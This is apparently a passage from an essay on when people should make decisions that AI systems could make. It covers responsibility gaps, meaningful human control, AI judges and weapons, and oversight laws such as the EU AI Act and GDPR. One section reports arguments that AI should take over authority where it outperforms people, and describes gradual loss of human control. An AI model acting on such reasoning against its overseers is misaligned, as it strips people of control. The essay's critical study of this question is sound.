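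Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that some diagnoses lead to an obvious treatment, but treatment for diabetes, depression or high blood pressure varies widely, partly because patients need different things. There are too many combinations of diagnoses and patient needs to list the right action for each beforehand, so they recommend that a person see the prediction and decide.

### Cases nobody foresaw

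The stronger argument for individual review concerns cases that the designers never considered. Suppose the screening committee had women in their fifties in mind when it chose 1%, and a woman of 88 with advanced heart failure gets a score of 3%. The model's prediction is correct, but recalling her would mean weeks of tests for a cancer that would probably never trouble her. Her age and illness make the ratio wrong for her, and no test of the model's accuracy would reveal that. In Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg, the unusual fact made the prediction itself wrong.

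The committee can add a rule about age and illness once someone has pointed this out, but it can't add rules for cases nobody has thought of. Agrawal and colleagues quote the economist Jean Tirole, who notes that the parties to a contract could have foreseen a rise in the price of oil but may never have thought about it. Aristotle similarly observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that because a law is general, it will apply to cases its author did not have in mind, and a fair judge then decides as the author would have done if present.

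Agrawal and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that people should handle the hardest cases. They suppose that people know the best action in very common situations and can program it. In very rare situations, where nobody can predict what is happening, no action is known to be better than a cautious default, which a machine can apply as well as a person. That leaves people with the situations in between, which are too uncommon for anyone to have worked out the best action but clear enough for a prediction to help. Better prediction adds some of the rare situations to this middle group. The group may also lose some of its more common situations, because developers can study how people handle them and program the answers.

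This reasoning depends on having a safe default and a way to tell when to use it. A driverless car in a confusing situation can often pull over. The screening system has no such option for the woman of 88, since recalling her and sending her home both have drawbacks. Her mammogram also looks ordinary, so it would not trigger a safe default even if one existed.

Unforeseen cases are therefore a reason for individual review even when a system tests well. The strength of that reason depends on how common and how serious such cases are. If one woman in 5,000 has circumstances that the committee overlooked, and each review takes three minutes, finding her takes 250 hours, assuming that the reviewer notices. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a reviewer free to make exceptions will also make bad ones. For screening,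 letting the woman or her family doctor ask for an exception might take less time.

The calculation changes where unforeseen cases are common. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how difficult the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Automation works well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (mistaken targets) |
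| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

More data would help a military identify targets correctly, but it would not clarify the aims of a campaign. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to respond to a system that handles one problem well by presenting it with a different one. Fraudsters do the same to banks. When opponents deliberately create unfamiliar situations, rules written in advance go out of date faster, which strengthens the case for having people who can depart from them.

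### Whether AI could learn what people value

One objection is that AI could learn people's values and choose for them. The assumption that Agrawal and colleagues made in 2019 is less plausible now that developers routinely train language models on people's ratings of their answers. People are also not especially good at predicting what someone else would choose. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006) reviewed studies that asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and asked relatives or other representatives to guess their answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time. A model given years of a patient's messages might well do better.

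The objection is strong when the decision is about one patient's own treatment. Most people think that an unconscious patient should get what she would have wanted, so a good prediction of her wishes nearly settles the decision. But the prediction helps only because people have already decided that her wishes should count.

Shared choices are harder because people want different things. Suppose a model correctly learns that three women want recall thresholds of 1%, 2% and 9%. A woman with a 3% chance of cancer would be recalled if the threshold were set at their median, 2%, but sent home if it were set at their average, 4%. The model could also learn which method each of them prefers, but they may disagree about that too. Societies usually end such disagreements with a procedure, such as a vote, whose result binds even the people who wanted a different outcome.

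A model of people's values describes the values they held when the data were collected. Members of a screening panel may change their minds after hearing that some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. If the data come from past decisions, the model may learn old prejudices along with considered views.

An AI system could still choose a threshold, but that does not settle whether its choice should have authority over the people it affects. People would not normally accept a perfect election forecast as a reason to cancel the vote, because voters care about making the decision as well as about who wins. Someone who cares only about results will find this argument less persuasive, particularly if the voters' decision leads to deaths.

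### The dispute of November 2026

That disagreement became public among the heads of the largest AI companies in November 2026. In the Axios report *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI that far surpasses people). As Mills described the reasoning, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with driverless cars, which they argue people should use once the evidence shows that the cars are safer. Critics see a slippery slope towards giving up free will.

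Mills linked the view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

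Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but described his view of automating particular tasks as "mixed", according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as calling more freedom for AI "clearly desirable in many cases" of this kind, because it would save lives. He also accepted that companies may need to slow or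 stop some uses, to protect jobs or to limit how far AI develops more powerful AI by itself.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that at the end of the month Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while their products did nothing different.

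Observers disagree about how to read Amodei's reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable and finds the reply consistent with Amodei's public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. BNN Bloomberg (2026), in *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI are ‘absurd’*, notes that the reply did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks need not contradict the reply, since a hospital could let AI run a life-critical task while people decide what the task is for. At least in public, Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject letting AI govern society.

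Amodei's distinction between doing a task and governing is close to the one between applying a threshold and choosing it. It also limits the comparison with driverless cars. Crash records can show that a car drives more safely than a person because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad, but such records can't settle how a society should divide its money or whom it should punish. Many tasks, though, include small governing decisions. A car's designers must decide how much delay to accept to lower the risk to pedestrians, and a screening threshold determines who gets care. An AI system that set such numbers for thousands of services would hold a good deal of power, even if each service looked like an ordinary task.

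*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control in this way without anyone deciding to give it up. In the paper's account, economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work and take part. As AI replaces people in one function after another, institutions have less reason to look after them, and organisations that refuse to automate lose out to those that do. Dean Ball, a senior OpenAI employee, describes a related "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will sideline humans. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

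Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests on incentives that may be weaker than they expect, and governments could change some of them through taxes or law. But if the argument is right, a society could automate only tasks, as Amodei recommends, and still end up with people governing very little. A hospital that weighs false alarms against missed cases would not see this danger in its own figures, because no single hospital's decision causes it.

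## Responsibility and the claim to a human decision

People can decide what a system is for without making anyone accountable for what it does. Suppose the hospital has chosen a sensible threshold, but its scan reader misses a bleed and the patient dies. The family will want to know who is to blame, and a low average error rate will not satisfy them. A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), gives a strict rule for this problem. It states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision.

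### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) gave the problem its usual name in *The responsibility gap*. He observed that control of a machine normally passes from maker to user along with the instructions. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning fits neither case. He imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The building's owner never set the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would learn there.

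Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots*. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them as prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He argued that blaming the officer who sent the aircraft would be unfair if the aircraft really chose its own target, and that punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer.

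The argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has that control or foresight over a particular act of a learned system.
3. It makes no sense to blame the system.
4. So when a learned system does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.
5. Some acts are wrong unless there is someone who can fairly take the blame.

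Therefore people should not leave those acts to a learned system.

Matthias accepted the first four steps but not the conclusion. He thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to change its moral and legal practices. Sparrow added the fifth step because he held that an army owes even its enemies someone who answers for their deaths. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, sees a similar gap in international law, which governs human decisions and so does not cover killings without human intervention.

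### Objections to the argument

One objection to the claim about foresight is that people can predict how often a system will fail even if they can't predict which cases it will get wrong. A hospital whose scan reader is wrong 5% of the time knows to expect about 50 misreadings among tomorrow's 1,000 patients, though not which patients will be affected. A driver who shuts their eyes for five seconds doesn't know whom they will hit either, and nobody accepts that as an excuse. Matthias anticipated this objection. He wrote that if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this guarantees nothing about any one lift and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. That seems to dismiss the objection too quickly, because even if the error rate doesn't make the hospital to blame for each misreading, it does let people ask whether the hospital was right to take the risk. The objection is weaker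 when a system fails in a way that nobody had thought of, as when training a language model on insecure code affected its answers on other subjects.

The law often makes people pay for harm that they could neither control nor foresee. An employer is usually liable for a delivery driver's careless turn, and a tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does if it escapes, however good the cage was. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. A supplier that has to pay 400,000 for each of five deaths a year will gain by spending a million to prevent them, whether or not anyone thinks it was at fault.

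But paying compensation is different from deserving blame. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, cites a European Commission report that distinguishes between having nobody to pay damages, nobody to blame and nobody to give a public account of what happened. Strict liability deals with the first problem, but it may still leave some victims without compensation, because one wrong reading from a system with a known error rate does not necessarily prove a defect.

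Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, since a general who volunteers has less reason to complain than an officer whom a court picks out afterwards. However, the general may have done nothing wrong. Relatives asking why a soldier died would learn who had agreed to take the blame, but might not learn the reasons for the killing.

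Sparrow thought people could blame a machine only if its suffering moved us as a person's does. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers' lives. He expected future autonomous weapons to resemble child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices to weaken an adult's responsibility but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves. Danaher describes another model, from the philosopher Christian List. People already hold companies responsible although a company feels nothing, and some AI systems might be similar. But a company has money to pay a fine and managers who can change its behaviour, and an AI system would need something equivalent before blaming it made any difference.

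Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, either responsibility for the harm traces back to some person, in which case there is no gap, or it doesn't, in which case the demand for someone to blame is mistaken. Nobody looks for a culprit when lightning strikes a house, for example. The comparison is imperfect because hospitals choose to install scan readers. Even if nobody at the hospital deserves blame, the family can reasonably expect the hospital to explain why it used the system and what it knew about the errors. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that some writers on the gap are concerned with punishment and others with this duty to explain and justify. Tigard's argument is much stronger against a demand for punishment than against a demand for an explanation.

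Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and welcomes some of them. He focuses on tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Someone who makes such a choice may feel guilty whatever they do, and others may unfairly punish them. Handing the choice to another person just moves the burden, as social media companies do when they pay moderators to look at traumatic material. A machine feels no distress, so Danaher argues that people should sometimes let it choose and not insist on finding someone responsible.

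Danaher limits his case for delegation to reliable systems and tragic choices, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. Critics reply that whoever delegates the choice remains responsible for it. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice that follows is not. Organisations may also use machines to hide their own part in causing harm. For example, a hospital manager could describe every misread scan as a tragedy when most are mistakes.

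Sparrow's requirement that someone be able to take the blame is hard to accept for medicine in general. Patients die in well-run hospitals through nobody's fault, and this is not a reason to close the hospitals. The requirement is more plausible when people harm someone on purpose, such as by killing an enemy or imprisoning an offender.

### The clerk who approves 300 cases an hour

One way to avoid a responsibility gap is to keep systems under meaningful human control. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, building on a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

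Tracking requires the system, including the people who work with it, to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background does not track the right thing, even if all its answers so far are correct, because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person does not have to be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when they crash, but their responsibility traces back to their decision to drink before driving.

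Suppose a benefits office uses a system that recommends stopping some people's payments, and a clerk approves 300 recommendations an hour, or one every 12 seconds. One claimant lost her payments because she missed an appointment, and her file contains a letter showing she was in hospital that day. Reading the file would take four minutes. If the system ignores letters, the clerk will approve the recommendation whether or not the letter is there, so the arrangement fails the tracking condition.

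It probably fails the tracing condition as well. The clerk knows that an angry claimant will complain to him, but he doesn't know how the system works or where it tends to go wrong. The developers know that the system ignores letters, but they assume the clerk reads them. The manager who set the pace may know neither fact. Each of them has only part of what the condition requires. The decisions are therefore not under meaningful human control, even though a person is in the loop for every one.

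The office would need 19 more clerks to spend four minutes on every case. But if only 15 of the 300 files contain a letter, the system could send those to the clerk, who could read them all in an hour. The head of the office could study the system's errors in the remaining cases and accept responsibility for letting it decide them. This arrangement might meet both conditions even though nobody approves most of the decisions individually.

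The two conditions therefore explain why routine approval is worth so little, but they don't provide a way to measure control. Someone still has to decide which reasons matter and how reliably the system must respond to them. A system under meaningful control can still do harm, because its controllers may have bad aims. If the head of the office wanted to stop as many payments as possible, and the system did that, responsibility for the harm would be easy to trace.

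### The moral crumple zone

The clerk's name is on the form, so the clerk is likely to be blamed if the claimant's case reaches the newspapers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people tend to blame the nearest human operator when a system fails, even though that operator had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

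One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But the designers had given them misleading information, and the plant's managers had known about a clogging problem for weeks without shutting down the reactor to fix it.

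The article opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Bainbridge's work on monitoring suggests that a company should expect lapses when it relies on someone to watch a system for hours while little happens.

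Elish's cases show how blame can fall on the wrong person, though a few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. They also show a danger in adding a reviewer to close a responsibility gap. Matthias considered having an expert check each diagnosis from a lung cancer detection system and take responsibility for it, but he rejected the idea because the system was meant for places that had no such expert. The clerk's case suggests a further objection, that a reviewer can accept responsibility on paper without gaining any real control. Sparrow raised a similar doubt about fighter pilots who decide whether to fire but rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft.

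### Objections that accuracy cannot answer

Some people object to machine decisions even when someone can be blamed for them. Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged, in each case, that the killing is justified. On this view, killing someone without that judgement wrongs them even if they were a lawful target and the machine made no mistake.

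The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, shares much of this concern. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* argues that letting machines make life-and-death decisions diminishes the moral agency of the people who use them and the dignity of the people they attack. The ICRC blog article *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Owuamanam's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) adds that automated force will do the most harm to those least able to build or resist it.

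*Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that autonomous weapons are no less respectful than weapons that armies already accept. A soldier under artillery fire gets no personal consideration from the crew miles away. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that an officer at least decided to attack that position. They can also accept the comparison and condemn some existing weapons, as Sparrow does with anti-personnel mines. A harder objection is that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians. Suppose human soldiers would kill 100 civilians by mistake in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 60. Someone who insists on human decisions would have to justify the 40 additional deaths by appealing to the dignity of the people killed.

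The argument for human judges in court is more democratic. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect accuracy to become a weaker reason for keeping human judges as machines improve. They propose a stronger reason, which they call role-reversibility, the idea that people who judge others should be open to judgement in the same way. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of god". An AI judge does not face the prospect of standing trial, so they suggest that courts will be ready for robot judges when they also have robot defendants.

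This seems to describe juries better than judges, since a well-paid judge is unlikely to face a charge of stealing food. A judge may also find it easier to imagine being in the dock when the defendant has a similar background. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For example, if the aim is to stop judges from imposing penalties they would never accept themselves, citizens could vote on the penalties a machine applies, knowing they might one day face them.

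In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq found no strong case for a general right of this kind, partly because human decisions have many of the faults that people fear in machines. Nobody can look inside a judge's head to see what produced a sentence, and judges have prejudices too. Huq proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Huq's proposal also covers fair procedure, privacy and equality.

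### A sentencing machine

Suppose a country has a machine that sentences offenders more accurately and consistently than any judge. A sentence is accurate here if it matches a scale set by the legislature, which decided after public debate what sentences are for and how much weight each kind of circumstance should get. The scale is needed because sentencing, unlike reading a scan, has no correct answer to discover. Judges who try to follow the scale miss it by eight months on average, because some are harsher than others and all of them get tired. The machine misses it by one month. Over 1,000 cases, the machine avoids 7,000 months of error, or more than 580 years, some of which people would have wrongly spent in prison.

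Huq's argument gives the country a good reason to use the machine, as long as defendants can see how it reached its result and challenge its mistakes. A right to a human decision would be worth very little to an offender who would serve eight months too long without the machine.

On Sparrow's account, machine sentencing would leave nobody to answer for a given sentence. That loss seems fairly small here, because the legislature chose the scale and a senior judge who understood the machine could take responsibility for using it, which would satisfy the tracing condition. The state could also compensate people it imprisoned by mistake. Danaher might even see an advantage in using the machine when a sentence is a tragic choice, as when prison would do justice to a victim but leave a child without a parent. However, the distress judges feel in such cases may be useful, because a society where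 nobody finds it hard to send people to prison may do it too easily.

The loss is larger for defenders of role-reversibility. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) would keep some human judgement even if machines became better "in every utilitarian sense", because they think mercy cannot be automated. The legislature could require the machine to give shorter sentences to offenders with young children, but that would be one more rule. They think mercy comes from a person who could have been in the offender's place. A sceptic will reply that the eight months of error come partly from mercy that depends on the judge's sympathies.

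The public might also trust the court less. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. That would be a practical reason for caution, although opinions might change once people had experience with AI judges.

An appeal to a person could restore much of what is missing. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 offenders appeal, and a judge who may only shorten sentences takes six months off 40 of them out of mercy. Even if every reduction counts as an error, the total error rises from 1,000 months to 1,240, compared with 8,000 if judges had decided every case. If the judge sentenced all 200 afresh, with the usual inconsistency, the total would be 2,400 months. Either way, the country would keep most of the gain, and everyone could ask for a human decision.

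The option of appealing to a human judge has value even to the 800 people who would never see one. Most convictions in American courts follow guilty pleas, yet few people think this makes the right to a jury worthless. Someone who thinks every offender should face a human judge will still not be satisfied. A more serious problem is that offenders with good lawyers would probably appeal more often, so mercy would go to those who could afford to ask for it. The court could reduce this unfairness by paying for a lawyer for everyone.

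The appeal would also need a judge with enough time to read the case and enough authority to change the result. A judge who dealt with 300 appeals an hour would be in the same position as the benefits clerk. An appeal can also help only if the harm is reversible. An offender who wins after three months can go home early, but an appeal can't help someone a weapon has already killed, so a person who is owed a human decision about the use of lethal force against them must get it before the weapon fires.

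## When the law requires a person to decide

Several civil laws already give people a role in automated decisions, but in different ways. Some require suppliers to build systems that people can oversee. Others require a person to make the decision. A third kind lets a machine decide but entitles anyone affected to ask for a human review. A lender could comply with this third kind even if nobody read an application until the applicant asked for a review.

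### Systems that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. Annex III lists most of these systems by use, including those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness, decide on public benefits or assist judges. AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, can also count as high-risk.

The article's first paragraph, in the text on the European Commission's website, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The third paragraph requires the oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The supplier can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the customer to carry out. Article 26 separately requires the customer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training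 and authority.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable these people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong. The supplier of the scan reader would therefore have to tell radiologists that it does poorly on blurred images. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 0.3 is a probability of bleeding or a position in a ranking.

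The clause on automation bias requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, not that they rely on it less. A supplier might therefore argue that a warning on the login screen is enough. But radiologists who know that suggestions can be wrong may still accept a wrong one.

Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, or decide not to use the system. They must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". This is easy with a system that reads scans, but harder with an agent halfway through moving patient records between two databases, because stopping it at once could leave some records in neither.

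These paragraphs do not require a person to look at each output. A hospital could let the scan reader send out reports by itself while a radiologist watched and could step in. By contrast, the benefits clerk who approves 300 recommendations an hour might have a manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, but whether these make the oversight effective depends on the pace of the work, which the supplier does not set.

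The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The reason, according to the Act's recital 73 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), is that an incorrect match has serious consequences. The recital adds that the two people may come from the same organisation and that one may be the system's operator.

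Requiring the two people to check each match separately can prevent many errors. Suppose a system wrongly matches 100 passers-by to a list of wanted people, and each checker notices 80% of wrong matches. If the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, about 4 wrong matches get through. If the second checker always agrees with the first, 20 do. Even when the checkers work separately, more than 4 will get through if the same lookalikes fool them both. The rule also doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone, since there is no match to confirm. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum work if they consider the double check disproportionate, though a wrong match probably does the most harm in these settings.

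None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally imposed them from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the stated reason was that the technical standards and the bodies that assess products were not ready. The regulation also softened a duty that already applies. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

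### How a system can leave the high-risk class

A supplier can avoid Article 14 altogether if its system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four ways to qualify:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
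- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a supplier cannot avoid high-risk classification simply by having a person approve every output. Classification depends on the purpose the supplier intends for the system, which a reviewer does not change. At most, the reviewer's role can help show that the system's own task is minor.

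The draft's examples show how minor a system's role must be to avoid being classed as high-risk. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, but software that scores or ranks them does not. A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, but one that recommends what to do in a particular case is not, because the Commission regards a specific recommendation as playing a decisive role. The system that recommends stopping a claimant's payments would therefore be high-risk even if the clerk read every letter in every file.

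Human review makes the most difference under the exemption for detecting patterns. Suppose a teacher has marked a set of essays, and software finds that the marks are lower than those the teacher gave similar essays last year. The software can be exempt if the head of department rereads the essays and decides whether to change the marks, but not if it changes the marks by itself. The draft interprets "proper" review as meaningful and comprehensive, covering what the teacher considered as well as what the software found. For this, the software should explain each discrepancy, not merely flag it.

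Suppliers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption, though they must document their reasoning and register the system. A system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as their health, behaviour or finances, is always high-risk, so a consumer credit score can never qualify. The Commission would also assess linked components together, including AI agents that work with one another, so a supplier could not gain the exemption by splitting a hiring system into parts that each look harmless.

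The exemption for patterns is odd because the head of department's review takes the software out of the high-risk class, and Article 14 then no longer obliges the supplier to support that review by explaining the software's limits or warning about automation bias.

### Decisions reserved for people

Canada's federal government decides which of its own decisions need a person by looking at their consequences. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must assess a system's impact before using it and publish the results. In the 2023 text, the levels and the human part at each were as follows:

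| Level | Impact | How lasting | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | None required |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | None required |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

At the two higher levels, people must also be able to intervene at specific points before the final decision, so a signature at the end is not enough. A department's most senior official must also approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV one. Staff who work with level IV systems must take recurring training, and the department must be able to verify that they completed it.

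The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that only assist, including those where an officer makes the final decision. The department must still test such a system for bias and monitor its outcomes. The government amended the directive in June 2025 after its fourth review, according to its *Progress on AI in government* page.

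Health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, and many use software to do so. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars that software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must also take account of the individual patient, and may not rely solely on data about groups.

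The ban covers only outcomes that go against the patient, although the rule that only professionals may make "a determination of medical necessity" would, read literally, cover approvals too. Suppose an insurer lets its software approve 850 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 150 to a doctor. The doctor can overturn the software's proposed refusals but not its approvals, so patients gain even if the doctor is no more accurate than the software, although the insurer may pay for some unnecessary care. The effect is the opposite when a radiologist checks only the scans that a system has flagged, because she can dismiss a real bleed but cannot find one the system missed.

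### Human review on request

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It covers decisions that have legal effects, such as ending a benefit, or that affect someone to a similar degree, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

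The United Kingdom inherited this article and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there may now automate significant decisions without meeting one of the exceptions, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful.

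Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation of it. They cannot refuse if they consented or if the decision is based on a law or contract. An organisation that receives a valid refusal must normally set the decision aside or have a person reconsider it. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, separately requires suppliers to have people manage and supervise "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in medicine, hiring and lending. Malaysia's data protection regulator consulted in 2025 on guidelines that would let people refuse solely automated decisions and request a human review.

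These rights are valuable to the people who use them, and they create far less work for organisations than reviewing every decision. But they also correct far fewer mistakes, so they are a poor way to make decisions more accurate. Suppose a lender automatically refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. If ten of those 100 ask for a review and the reviewer corrects half of these cases, five people get their loans. By reading all 1,000 files, the same reviewer would have corrected 50 refusals, but this would take 250 hours at 15 minutes a file.

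In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a separate package also known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the proposal, an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Whether automation is "necessary" in that case is currently open to argument. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU's data protection authorities said the change needed clarification.

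Article 22 remains as it was, and the proposed change may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had yet to agree its own. The Parliament's talks stopped in December because of divisions within its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation.

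### When advice counts as a decision

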